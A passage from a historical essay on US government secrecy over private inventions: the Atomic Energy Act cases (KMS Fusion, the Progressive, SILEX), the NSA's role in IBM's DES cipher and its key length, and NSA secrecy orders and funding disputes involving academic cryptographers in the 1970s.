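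Officials were also never quite sure that Congress had meant to cover private work. In 1947 the Attorney General thought it probably had, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt, which Congress did not do. The question mattered little while only government contractors were producing nuclear secrets. In 1960 several companies took an interest in gas centrifuges, spinning machines that might enrich uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission's staff spent much of the decade drafting a rule on private Restricted Data. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer said the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to such data. The department later softened its position, but the Commission never issued the rule.

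The Atomic Energy Commission mostly relied on requests and bargains to keep private research secret. In 1950, at the Commission's request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed. Quist also records that four companies with permits for centrifuge research stopped in the 1960s because the Commission asked them to. The Commission signed "no-fund" contracts with other firms, which received no money but accepted the secrecy rules. A company could lose the rights to its inventions under such a contract. Under section 2182, a nuclear invention made under any contract with the Commission belongs to the Commission, even if the Commission paid nothing, unless it waives its claim.

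### KMS Fusion

In late 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about laser fusion. In laser fusion, lasers fired at a pellet of heavy hydrogen make it implode until its nuclei fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel before igniting it, so the work was close to weapon design.

Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind the company's plan, gave his account in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008). Brueckner had been studying laser fusion under a Commission grant when his calculations unexpectedly showed the pellet imploding. He told the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to protect his position by applying for patents. The Commission also told him, in 1969, that his work was classified and that he had to stop. Brueckner and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, appealed to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn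 Seaborg, let the company continue in secret. Almost forty years later, Brueckner thought the Commission had been strict but fair and had delayed them by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the period give a different impression.

The secrecy did hurt KMS in other ways. The Livermore weapons laboratory had run its own classified laser fusion programme since at least 1963 (Mehlhorn, 2024, *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy*). In 1972 Livermore scientists published the case for compressing fuel with lasers in *Nature*, including points that secrecy had kept out of Brueckner's papers. The agency that controlled what KMS could publish also funded Livermore, KMS's main competitor. Brueckner applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970, but it was not issued until October 1981. He had assigned the rights to KMS and earned nothing from it.

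Physics ruined the business, though. In 1974 KMS Fusion, the subsidiary set up to do the work, announced that it had produced neutrons from fusion and promised electricity for the grid within ten years. Its results fell far short of its simulations, and Brueckner recalled that the estimate of the laser energy needed was a thousand times too low. He left the company that year. Siegel died in March 1975 while testifying to Congress. The company survived on government contracts, and the GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) praised its work on making fuel targets. The government did not decide to declassify parts of the field until December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

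KMS is the closest case in the nuclear record to a company that reported a discovery in confidence and then received an order to stop. It is an imperfect example because officials had some claim on Brueckner's ideas even without the doctrine of automatic secrecy. He had consulted on weapons at Los Alamos in 1953 and had made the discovery with the Commission's money.

### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no such ties, worked out from independent research roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates and wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its technical accuracy.

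Officials decided that parts of the article were Restricted Data. They asked the magazine not to publish it and offered to help remove those parts, but the editors refused. On 9 March, ten days after officials received the article, the Justice Department obtained a temporary order against publication, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court declined to speed up the appeal.

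While the appeal was pending, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen put much the same information in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government stopped a student paper in Berkeley from printing it, but a Madison newspaper published it on 16 September. The next day the Justice Department dropped both cases, and it never prosecuted anyone. The magazine was free to print its article after a six-month delay. It had spent about $250,000 on legal costs, which the judge refused to make the government pay.

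The government also helped confirm the secret it was trying to keep. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, swore in a public affidavit that the article correctly described the bomb's basic principles. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that such statements themselves breached security. The department classified their letter, then released it the day before a congressional hearing on the case. The four, DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues, later wrote *Born Secret* (1981), a critical book about the affair.

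### The constitutional argument

In 1971, the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Critics of the Atomic Energy Act argue that automatic secrecy removes this burden. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that, to stop a magazine from publishing an article under the Act, the government did not need to show that anyone had classified the article's contents or leaked them. It only had to show that the contents fitted the statutory definition and that the magazine would publish them with the state of knowledge the Act requires.

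The magazine's lawyers added that the definition was too broad because it covered all information on the subject from any source, including facts already in print. They also called it too vague, because a citizen has no reliable way to learn what officials have declassified and so cannot tell in advance which statements are illegal. The government replied that facts published separately can become secret again when someone assembles them, which would mean that an author could commit a crime by compiling material from public libraries.

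The main reply is that wrongly stopping a magazine article deprives readers of it for a while, whereas wrongly permitting publication may lead to enormous numbers of deaths and cannot be undone. Secrecy from birth gives officials time to assess a new idea before it spreads. The government also pointed out that Congress had specifically authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, whereas in 1971 it had no such statute to rely on. Warren accepted most of this. He conceded that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and compared publishing it to printing troop movements in wartime.

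That comparison seems strained. A convoy can be sunk within days of the newspaper coming out, while a country that reads about a hydrogen bomb still needs years, an industrial base and an atomic bomb to trigger it. The reply defends secrecy for weapon designs much better than it defends this Act, which also covers the use of nuclear fuel to produce power. In 1956 an expert panel had advised Congress to confine automatic secrecy to weapons, but Congress did not act. Hansen's letter ended the case before any appeal court could rule, so the Act's reach over private ideas stayed unsettled.

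### SILEX

In 1998 the Energy Department responded to public criticism with a rule that only the energy secretary or deputy secretary could classify private work. They had to do so personally and in writing, and the department had to announce each decision.

The Department of Energy first used the rule in June 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992. In 1996 it sold the rights to evaluate and develop the process to USEC, an American enrichment company that the federal government still owned. The Federal Register (2001) announced that certain elements of the process were now Restricted Data, without saying which. The department classified them because a cheaper way to make reactor fuel could also be a cheaper way to make bombs.

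Officials had known about the process for years before the decision, and President Clinton had written to Congress about it in 1999, in connection with nuclear cooperation with Australia, so no single confidential report seems to have prompted the classification. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an official called the classification "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They had little reason to, because a company that hopes to sell enrichment technology needs the government's permission at almost every stage, and secrecy also keeps competitors from learning the details.

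*Secrecy News* later described SILEX as the only private invention ever classified in this way, then published a correction. A department official remembered at least one other case, involving a similar laser method, and a former official cited KMS Fusion. One of them also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to report as soon as a process worked, so that it could tell them what was secret. Nobody outside the government knows how many inventors responded.

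SILEX attracted investment despite being classified. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric and Hitachi's joint venture to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. Arms control groups, including the FAS, had objected that the process made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

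## IBM, the NSA and the Data Encryption Standard, 1971 to 1998

American law does not treat a cipher as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. When Horst Feistel, a researcher at IBM, designed a strong cipher around 1970, officials who wanted to control it could use the patent system, the export rules or persuasion. They seem to have used the patent system for four weeks. They also persuaded IBM to keep an important part of its work secret, which it did for about sixteen years.

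### Feistel's cipher and the secrecy order

Feistel had left Germany in 1934, and after the war he worked for the US Air Force on systems for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. He believed that the NSA had ended his cipher research there and then obstructed him at his next employer, according to Steven Levy's *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government* (2001), a history of civilian cryptography. He joined IBM in 1968 and built a cipher called Lucifer to protect personal records held on computers. Its best-known version had a 128-bit key. Lloyds Bank in London soon became a customer because it needed to protect the messages that made its new cash machines dispense money.

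IBM applied for a patent on Feistel's cipher on 30 June 1971. Alan Konheim, who was Feistel's manager, reports in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology* that the NSA's interest led to a secrecy order on 17 October 1973, which the government lifted 28 days later, on 14 November. Konheim says the NSA took "nearly a year and a half" to act, but by his own dates it took more than two years. The patent, Feistel's *Block Cipher Cryptographic System* (1974), was granted on 19 March 1974. That date is equally consistent with Konheim's account and with an ordinary wait for a patent.

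The order came too late to hide the idea, since Feistel had described his approach in *Scientific American* in May 1973. The NSA disliked the article, and Feistel later thought that only the Watergate scandal had stopped the agency from trying to shut down Lucifer. Victor Siber, an IBM patent lawyer at the time, suggested to Konheim that officials may have wanted the order to gain a bargaining advantage. This was a guess, but a plausible one, because the government was looking for a cipher of its own that autumn. Siber also recalled that IBM withdrew several European patent applications when the order arrived. Konheim searched for them and found nothing, but IBM may have withdrawn them before any patent office published them.

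### From Lucifer to a federal standard

The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a single cipher that every federal agency could use for unclassified computer data. It had little expertise in judging ciphers, so it asked the NSA for help. In May 1973 it invited proposals from industry. The few replies were disappointing, and the NSA began designing a cipher itself.

Then Howard Rosenblum, who ran research at the NSA, discovered that Walter Tuchman, an engineer at IBM's offices in Kingston, New York, was reworking Lucifer for general use. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the new version. The Bureau issued a second call on 27 August 1974 (Schneier, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*), and IBM entered its cipher. The Bureau consulted the NSA and judged IBM's entry the best. If the history has these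 events in the right order, the NSA helped judge a contest after working with one of the entrants.

The Bureau published the cipher for comment in 1975, held workshops on it, approved it in November 1976 and issued it in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. (NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history, gives 23 November 1977, which is probably a slip for 1976.)

### How the cipher works

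DES scrambles 64 bits at a time, enough for eight letters. It first rearranges the bits in a fixed order and splits them into two halves of 32 bits. In each of the sixteen rounds that follow, the cipher mixes one half with part of the key, uses the result to alter the other half, and then swaps the halves' roles. After the last round it undoes the opening rearrangement.

In symbols, with the starting halves called m₀ and m₁, round *i* produces a new half:

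m₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = m₍ᵢ₋₁₎ ⊕ f(kᵢ, mᵢ)

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Applying ⊕ twice with the same string restores the original, so a person with the key can run the rounds backwards and recover the message. This works for any f, but the choice of f determines how hard the cipher is to break.

Inside f, the cipher expands the 32 bits to 48 by using some of them twice. It combines these 48 bits with 48 of the 56 key bits, selected differently each round, and cuts the result into eight groups of six bits. Each group goes to its own S-box, a fixed table that lists a four-bit output for each of the 64 possible inputs. The cipher then rearranges the 32 output bits to produce the value of f.

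The S-boxes matter so much because everything else in DES is linear: each output bit is an XOR of input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, an attacker could write the whole cipher as simultaneous equations and solve for the key. Lucifer had two S-boxes, while Tuchman's team used eight and made them harder to analyze.

### Bargaining over 64 and 48 bits

The NSA was divided over whether to help. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American telephone traffic on a large scale, and the officials who put protecting American communications first prevailed.

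NSA officials then discussed what the agency's history calls "minimizing the damage". A single influential standard might drive competing ciphers off the market and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. Officials also asked whether a cipher could resist every attack except a massive search through the keys, which somebody with very expensive equipment could still carry out. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes and block attacks faster than a key search. It also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Censors had blacked out this bargaining in an earlier NSA release of the history.

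The public account at the time was milder. After newspapers and academics accused the NSA of sabotaging the standard and harassing cryptographers, Senate staff interviewed the people involved and reviewed more than 200 pages of documents. Their full study was classified. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. It also found that IBM had made all the decisions and had agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. It didn't mention that the NSA had asked for a 48-bit key.

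Tuchman denied any pressure. He said that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire", and told Konheim decades later that the limits of chip design had determined the key length. Chip design did limit the cipher, because IBM wanted all of it on one chip, and one of the designers gives the same reason for the size of the S-boxes. These limits probably ruled out Lucifer's 128 bits, but it is harder to believe that a chip with room for 56 key bits had none for eight more. The NSA's historian also had no obvious motive to invent a bargain that embarrassed the agency.

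The three accounts can mostly be reconciled if the NSA asked for 48 bits, IBM refused to go that low, and IBM's managers sincerely thought 56 were enough. "Convinced" would then be accurate but incomplete. Each bit removed halves the work of searching for a key, so on this reading the NSA sought a key 65,536 times easier to find than a 64-bit one and got one 256 times easier.

### Searching for the key

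Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, thought from the start that a 56-bit key was too short. In comments to the Bureau in May 1975, Diffie called the key size "at best barely adequate". He wrote that a large intelligence agency could probably afford a machine that would find a key within a day, and he suggested doubling the size.

According to the NBS report, the Bureau invited experts to a workshop in August 1976 and asked them to consider the design of a machine that could try every key. Bureau officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing equipment, which implies a computer testing about 134,000 keys a second. The critics had in mind many cheap chips working at once, each with its own share of the keys. This approach suits the problem unusually well because no chip has to wait for another. Most participants thought that a special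 machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The workshop also heard that the number of logic gates on a chip would grow from about 3,000 in 1975 to 250,000 in 1981.

Diffie and Hellman published their own design for a key-search machine in 1977. Diffie recalled that they began with a machine that took a week, and that the estimate was down to a day by the time they finished. Clayton, in a survey of key searches, gives the cost as $20 million. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. A million chips that each test a million keys a second would together test 10^12 keys a second, and so would try every key in about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. On average, they would find the right key halfway through.

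| Key length | Time to try every key at 10^12 a second |
|---|---|
| 48 bits | 4.7 minutes |
| 56 bits | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 214 days |
| 128 bits | about 10^19 years |

At one key a day for five years, the $20 million comes to about $11,000 a key, before electricity and repairs. A foreign intelligence service might pay that to read all of a bank's traffic, though a thief wouldn't pay it to get at one person's bank balance. The Senate committee reported that the overwhelming majority of scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for five to ten years. However, they were judging its use for unclassified government data, and the critics worried mainly about an opponent with a government's budget.

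Twenty years later, people were still arguing about the cost of a key search. *NSA response to key length report* (1996) is a reply by outside cryptographers to the NSA's criticism of their report on key lengths. The NSA had apparently put the price of a suitable search chip at about $1,000, but the cryptographers had a manufacturer's quotation for $10. They also pointed out that, by the NSA's own estimate, a Cray supercomputer, which is poorly suited to the job, could search all 56-bit keys in under 453 days.

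The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the matter by building a $250,000 machine that found a DES key in 56 hours in the summer of 1998, as Landau records in an article on the cipher. Trying every possible key in that time would have meant testing about 360 billion a second, so the machine ran at most at a little over a third of the speed that Diffie and Hellman had proposed, for an eightieth of the price. In January 1999, a search using the machine and about 100,000 other computers took 22 hours.

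Diffie (1998), in a foreword to the Foundation's book about the machine, expected people to keep using DES anyway because they had invested so much in the equipment. Landau judged that the cipher had stayed strong until the mid-1990s, several times longer than the government had reason to expect. Both may be right about ordinary users, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether an agency had secretly built a similar machine years earlier.

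### The attack IBM kept to itself

By 1974 IBM's team knew of a much cleverer way to attack ciphers than trying every key, which they called the T attack and cryptographers now call differential cryptanalysis. The main source for this is *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Don Coppersmith helped design the cipher, worked on the S-boxes himself, and admitted to strong opinions about their history.

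Somebody who tries to follow a message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. But suppose the attacker has two messages encrypted that differ in a known way, and follows only the difference between them. Both messages meet the same key bits, and

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the key cancels out. The attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input.

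The S-box then leaks a little information. For any chosen input difference, its 64 inputs form 32 pairs. If the output differences were evenly distributed, each of the 16 possible differences would occur for two pairs. In the first S-box of DES, however, the input difference 110100 produces only eight of the 16, and one of those, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

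The attacker can link such bets to predict a pattern of differences through all the rounds. Nearly all pairs of messages depart from this pattern somewhere. When a pair ends with the predicted difference, the attacker assumes it followed the pattern throughout and can deduce some of the key bits from it.

The probabilities multiply, so a designer wants every pattern to pass through many S-boxes and to have poor odds at each. IBM's team wrote rules to ensure this. No output difference could arise from more than eight of the 32 pairs, which kept the odds at each S-box to one in four at best. Changing a single input bit had to change at least two output bits. The rearrangement after the S-boxes had to send each box's four output bits to six different boxes in the next round, with some bits shared between neighbouring boxes, so that a small difference would spread quickly.

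The most dangerous pattern used three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. IBM added a rule to weaken it, which reduced its chance of success to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234, each time it occurred. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who later developed the attack in public, found a way to avoid predicting the first and last rounds. The pattern still had to succeed six times in the remaining twelve rounds, and 234 to the sixth power is about 1.6 × 10^14, which matches their estimate of how many messages the attack would need.

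That is far fewer than the 7.2 × 10^16 keys in a full search, and some people concluded that the attack was more practical. Coppersmith reasonably objected that an attacker can test keys on their own machine but has to get the target's machine, which holds the secret key, to encrypt all the chosen messages. Konheim describes a DES chip that needed 16 microseconds to encrypt each 64-bit block, so it would have taken about 81 years to encrypt them all.

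### Sixteen years of silence

IBM published the S-boxes themselves, because nobody could have used the cipher without them, but it kept the rules behind them secret. Coppersmith's explanation is that publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, the team accepted that this would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries". (The two AI labs that reported weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026 likewise consulted the government about what to disclose.)

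Tuchman remembered the request as more of an instruction. He told Levy, in remarks quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, about numbering the documents and locking them in safes because they were considered classified: "They said do it. So I did it." The legal basis for the classification is unclear. A company's own discovery wouldn't ordinarily qualify under today's rules, but Tuchman had accepted a clearance and was working with the NSA, which may have been enough of a connection to the government.

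It soon became public that IBM was keeping a secret. At a second workshop, experts found no fault with the cipher but complained that they couldn't assess it fully without the design rules. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. This could hardly have reassured anyone who already suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the S-boxes, a secret weakness that only it could use. In 1976, Hellman and six colleagues had worked out several of the rules from the published tables, apparently without realising what attack the rules were meant to stop.

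Other researchers later discovered the attack independently. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in a paper that broke four-round FEAL with only 20 chosen messages, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. American users of DES were safe from the attack regardless of IBM's silence, but NTT had released a cipher that was vulnerable to it. If the NSA was reading messages encrypted with such ciphers during those years, that was the competitive advantage gained by keeping the attack secret.

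Accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit. Coppersmith and Konheim say that IBM's researchers knew the attack independently. According to the Senate committee, the sensitive information came from the NSA's tests, and the committee found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. According to the agency's own history, it played a larger part in strengthening them. IBM may well have found something that the NSA already knew. The talk of an existing American advantage suggests this, since a discovery made by one company a few months earlier would hardly count as a national advantage.

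### Did the NSA weaken DES or protect it?

Critics made two separate charges, and the evidence on them points in opposite directions. They seem to have been wrong about the trapdoor. IBM hired James Simons, a mathematician who had worked for an NSA contractor, to look for weaknesses in its cipher, and he found no attack much better than trial and error. Coppersmith's explanation of the S-boxes doesn't depend on his word alone, because anyone can check the published tables against his rules and against Biham and Shamir's results. (His dates, and his account of the talks with the NSA, are another matter.)

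The agency said the same in private. In a secret lecture to NSA staff in about 1981, the lecturer called DES very strong and knew of no way to break it short of trying all the keys. The lecturer also said that the agency wasn't breaking DES, but refused to say whether it could. A lecturer speaking in secret had little reason to try to reassure critics, but a specialist in protecting communications may not have known everything that the agency's codebreakers could do.

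The critics were right about the key. The NSA wanted it shorter, and considered a cipher that only a rich opponent could break. Strengthening the S-boxes is consistent with this reading. If an agency removes every shortcut and shortens the key, attackers can break the cipher only by searching a huge number of possible keys, which very few organisations besides the NSA could have afforded in the 1970s.

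The NSA's own use of the standard is the best argument for a more generous view. The agency recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, and its director approved DES for some classified messages. Either decision would have been odd if the agency expected the Soviet Union to start searching 56-bit keys soon. The lecturer admitted, however, that DES was not designed to resist an opponent as strong as the Soviet Union, and that the NSA did not want to teach the world its best cryptography.

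In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and works with messages the attacker didn't choose. DES resisted it, but less well than it might have. Coppersmith described a stricter rule for the S-boxes that would have helped, but he didn't recall the team using that rule. So either the NSA didn't know about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it knew and didn't tell IBM.

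The dispute over a 48-bit key had the largest practical consequences. Diffie and Hellman's proposed machine would have tried every 48-bit key in less than five minutes, so a 48-bit standard might not have lasted the five years its defenders promised. IBM's refusal to go below 56 bits probably helped DES users as much as anything the NSA contributed to the S-boxes.

### What IBM gained and lost

IBM's cipher became the federal standard, and the NSA certified that it had no known mathematical weakness. This endorsement was valuable to IBM because it sold security to banks, which could not judge a cipher themselves. IBM had worried about the embarrassment of launching a cipher that somebody then broke, and NSA review was the best test available.

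In return, IBM accepted a key eight bits shorter and gave up the chance to charge other American manufacturers for DES. It offered the public a royalty-free licence under three patents, including Feistel's, to make, use and sell the cipher in the United States. Siber thought having IBM's own design as the standard was worth it. If his recollection of the European applications is right, IBM also lost any patents it might have obtained in Europe.

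IBM's researchers lost the credit for a major discovery, differential cryptanalysis, which cryptographers attribute to Biham and Shamir. The team also could not respond when outsiders accused them of helping to build a trapdoor. The suspicion lasted for most of two decades and was partly IBM's own doing. IBM did not accept every restriction, however. On the advice of the physicist Richard Garwin, it declined to make its researchers submit their papers for review before publication.

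No law compelled IBM to enter the Bureau's contest or to shorten the key. It could have sold a 64-bit cipher on its own, although it would have needed export licences to sell it abroad. But the Bureau relied on the NSA to judge the entries, so a company that wanted to supply the standard had to satisfy the NSA, whose own work would be harder if the cipher were strong.

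## Secrecy orders and paper reviews for academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1989

University cryptographers needed nobody's approval to publish, so the NSA had much less leverage over them than over IBM, which needed the agency's approval to supply the federal standard. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the Stanford critics of the DES key, published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced public-key cryptography.

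With an ordinary cipher such as DES, two people must securely exchange a secret key before they can communicate. In public-key cryptography, each person has a published key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a related private key, which is needed to decrypt those messages. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical method, RSA, in 1977. In a small example, the receiver multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the 7. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes RSA with primes of about fifty digits, and in 1977 nobody could factor a product that large.

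The NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, treats cryptography as a field that only governments had the resources to pursue seriously. Then a professor and some students found a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides. Officials feared that foreign governments would adopt the new methods and that their messages would become much harder to read.

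### The Meyer letter

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman took over the NSA in July 1977. On his first day, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's articles and was about to hold a conference at Cornell. Meyer argued that publishing articles on encryption could amount to exporting arms without a licence, and also mentioned the laws on atomic secrets and classified information. He listed the journal issues he objected to without naming the authors, and warned that such technologies "could have more than academic effect". Reporters at *Science* later discovered that he worked for the NSA.

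Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. In his memo he said he had already tried to avoid conflict with the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. This secrecy made it hard for the agency to cooperate even with researchers who wanted to respect its concerns. Schwartz replied, three days before the conference, that publication was legal. He considered the export law the only serious risk and thought a prosecution under it might well fail on First Amendment grounds. He said Stanford would defend Hellman if necessary, but could not pay a fine or serve a jail sentence for him.

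Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. Schwartz advised them not to, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills and because a long court case would do more harm to a student than to a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and nobody was arrested.

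MIT was more cautious. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August 1977, and about 7,000 people had sent stamped envelopes for the technical report its inventors offered. MIT held the copies back while its lawyers considered whether it could send them, and mailed them some months later.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that Meyer had acted on his own. If so, one employee with no authority to speak for the government delayed thousands of copies of a paper on a major discovery by writing a letter. The letter also helped the researchers by giving them a dispute about freedom to publish, which newspapers found much easier to support than an argument about key lengths.

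### Two secrecy orders in April 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. The same month, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler for telephone and radio users. At the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on both inventions on or about 21 April 1978.

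The orders probably came when they did because Nicolai's group, which had filed on 20 October, was nearing the end of the six-month wait after which it could file abroad without a licence. The agency seems to have waited until the deadline, which left little time for senior officials to ask whether the orders made sense.

Davida had put some of the material in a grant proposal, and his department's secretary may have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it. The secrecy order required him to name the people who had received it. He disliked this because it would involve his colleagues, and he worried that he might have to prove he hadn't leaked anything. He first heard of the order by telephone, while several students who were waiting to see him listened to his side of the call.

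The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had paid for some of the work. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* broke the story, *The New York Times* picked it up, and it spread across the country within days. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice rescinding the order. Inman said a middle manager had requested the order without realising that the material was already public.

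The House Committee on Government Operations also doubted that the NSA should have seen the application. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, if an agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency can ask for a secrecy order. The committee thought it plainly wrong to circulate applications in which the NSF held such an interest, but nobody had settled whether a research grant was enough to create one.

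Nicolai and his partners also contested their secrecy order publicly. Nicolai accused the NSA of a "general plan" to limit Americans' privacy, and the group hired a lawyer and a publicist. Inman complained that he heard from both on the same day, and that the publicist was using the order to advertise the scrambler, on the grounds that a device that worried the NSA must be worth buying. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, after almost six months, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

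Inman told Congress that his staff had been split over whether the scrambler was a threat, and told *Science* that he had personally chosen to "err on the side of national security". He also said the application had gone through a new review procedure, which he had introduced after the press took up Davida's case. That account doesn't fit the dates, because the scrambler order was issued at about the same time as Davida's, before any publicity. Perhaps the new panel reviewed an order already in force. The committee's report gives no official reason for lifting the order, but the agency had little reason to maintain it when its staff were divided and the inventor's case was well publicised.

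Both secrecy orders were lifted quickly by the standards of such orders, and neither inventor had to win in court. Davida had the stronger argument, since secrecy was pointless when others could already read the material. Nicolai's success is more interesting because the NSA's director gave way even though he thought the invention might be dangerous. The agency then made such orders harder to request. By 1980 a board of its most senior staff had to approve each one, and the agency had only seven in force, six of them on cipher inventions more than forty years old.

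### Who should fund the research

The NSF funded much of the work of researchers who never applied for a patent. In June 1975 a grant holder who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund research in cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's own lawyers knew of none either.

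Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten said that his lawyers had already checked. The visitors dropped the subject but remarked that they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to send them relevant proposals for technical comment, but Weingarten refused to accept secret objections of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Corry then wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of its grants. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this.

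Reading proposals gave the NSA early warning only if its reviewers understood them. They approved the proposal for a grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest may not have known where the research would lead either. The War Office had similarly missed the importance of Szilard's patent when it was disclosed to them in 1935.

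In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start its own small programme of unclassified university research, worth $2 million to $3 million a year. Inman welcomed this as a proposal that the NSA "assume responsibility for much of that work", which went further than Atkinson's suggestion. On 14 August 1980 an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of a grant proposal, citing an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day and explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself.

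Adleman refused the NSA's offer of funding because the agency might later classify his research and, if he resisted, could cut off the money without a hearing. Inman presented the offer as support for good science. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the funding would have supported the research and given the agency a say over it. Adleman eventually got an NSF grant. The House committee found no law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA authority over cryptographic research, and told the foundation to reject any NSA involvement on national security grounds, but it liked the idea of a small unclassified NSA programme.

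### Inman's case for limits

Inman decided that the NSA should argue its case in public. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director, and in January 1979 he made the case at length in a speech to a military communications association.

American scholars, he said, might publish the very weaknesses in foreign ciphers that the NSA was exploiting, or hit on the principles that protected the government's own equipment. Existing law could do little about either danger, and Inman knew of no limit at all on publishing private research in cryptography inside the United States. (Meyer had told the IEEE something very different.)

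Inman's proposed limits were more favorable to inventors than the Invention Secrecy Act. They would cover only a core of critical information, and the government would have to justify each restriction to a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and pay full and prompt compensation. His model was the Atomic Energy Act. He had a bill drafted, but the NSA's history describes it as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that threatened academic freedom.

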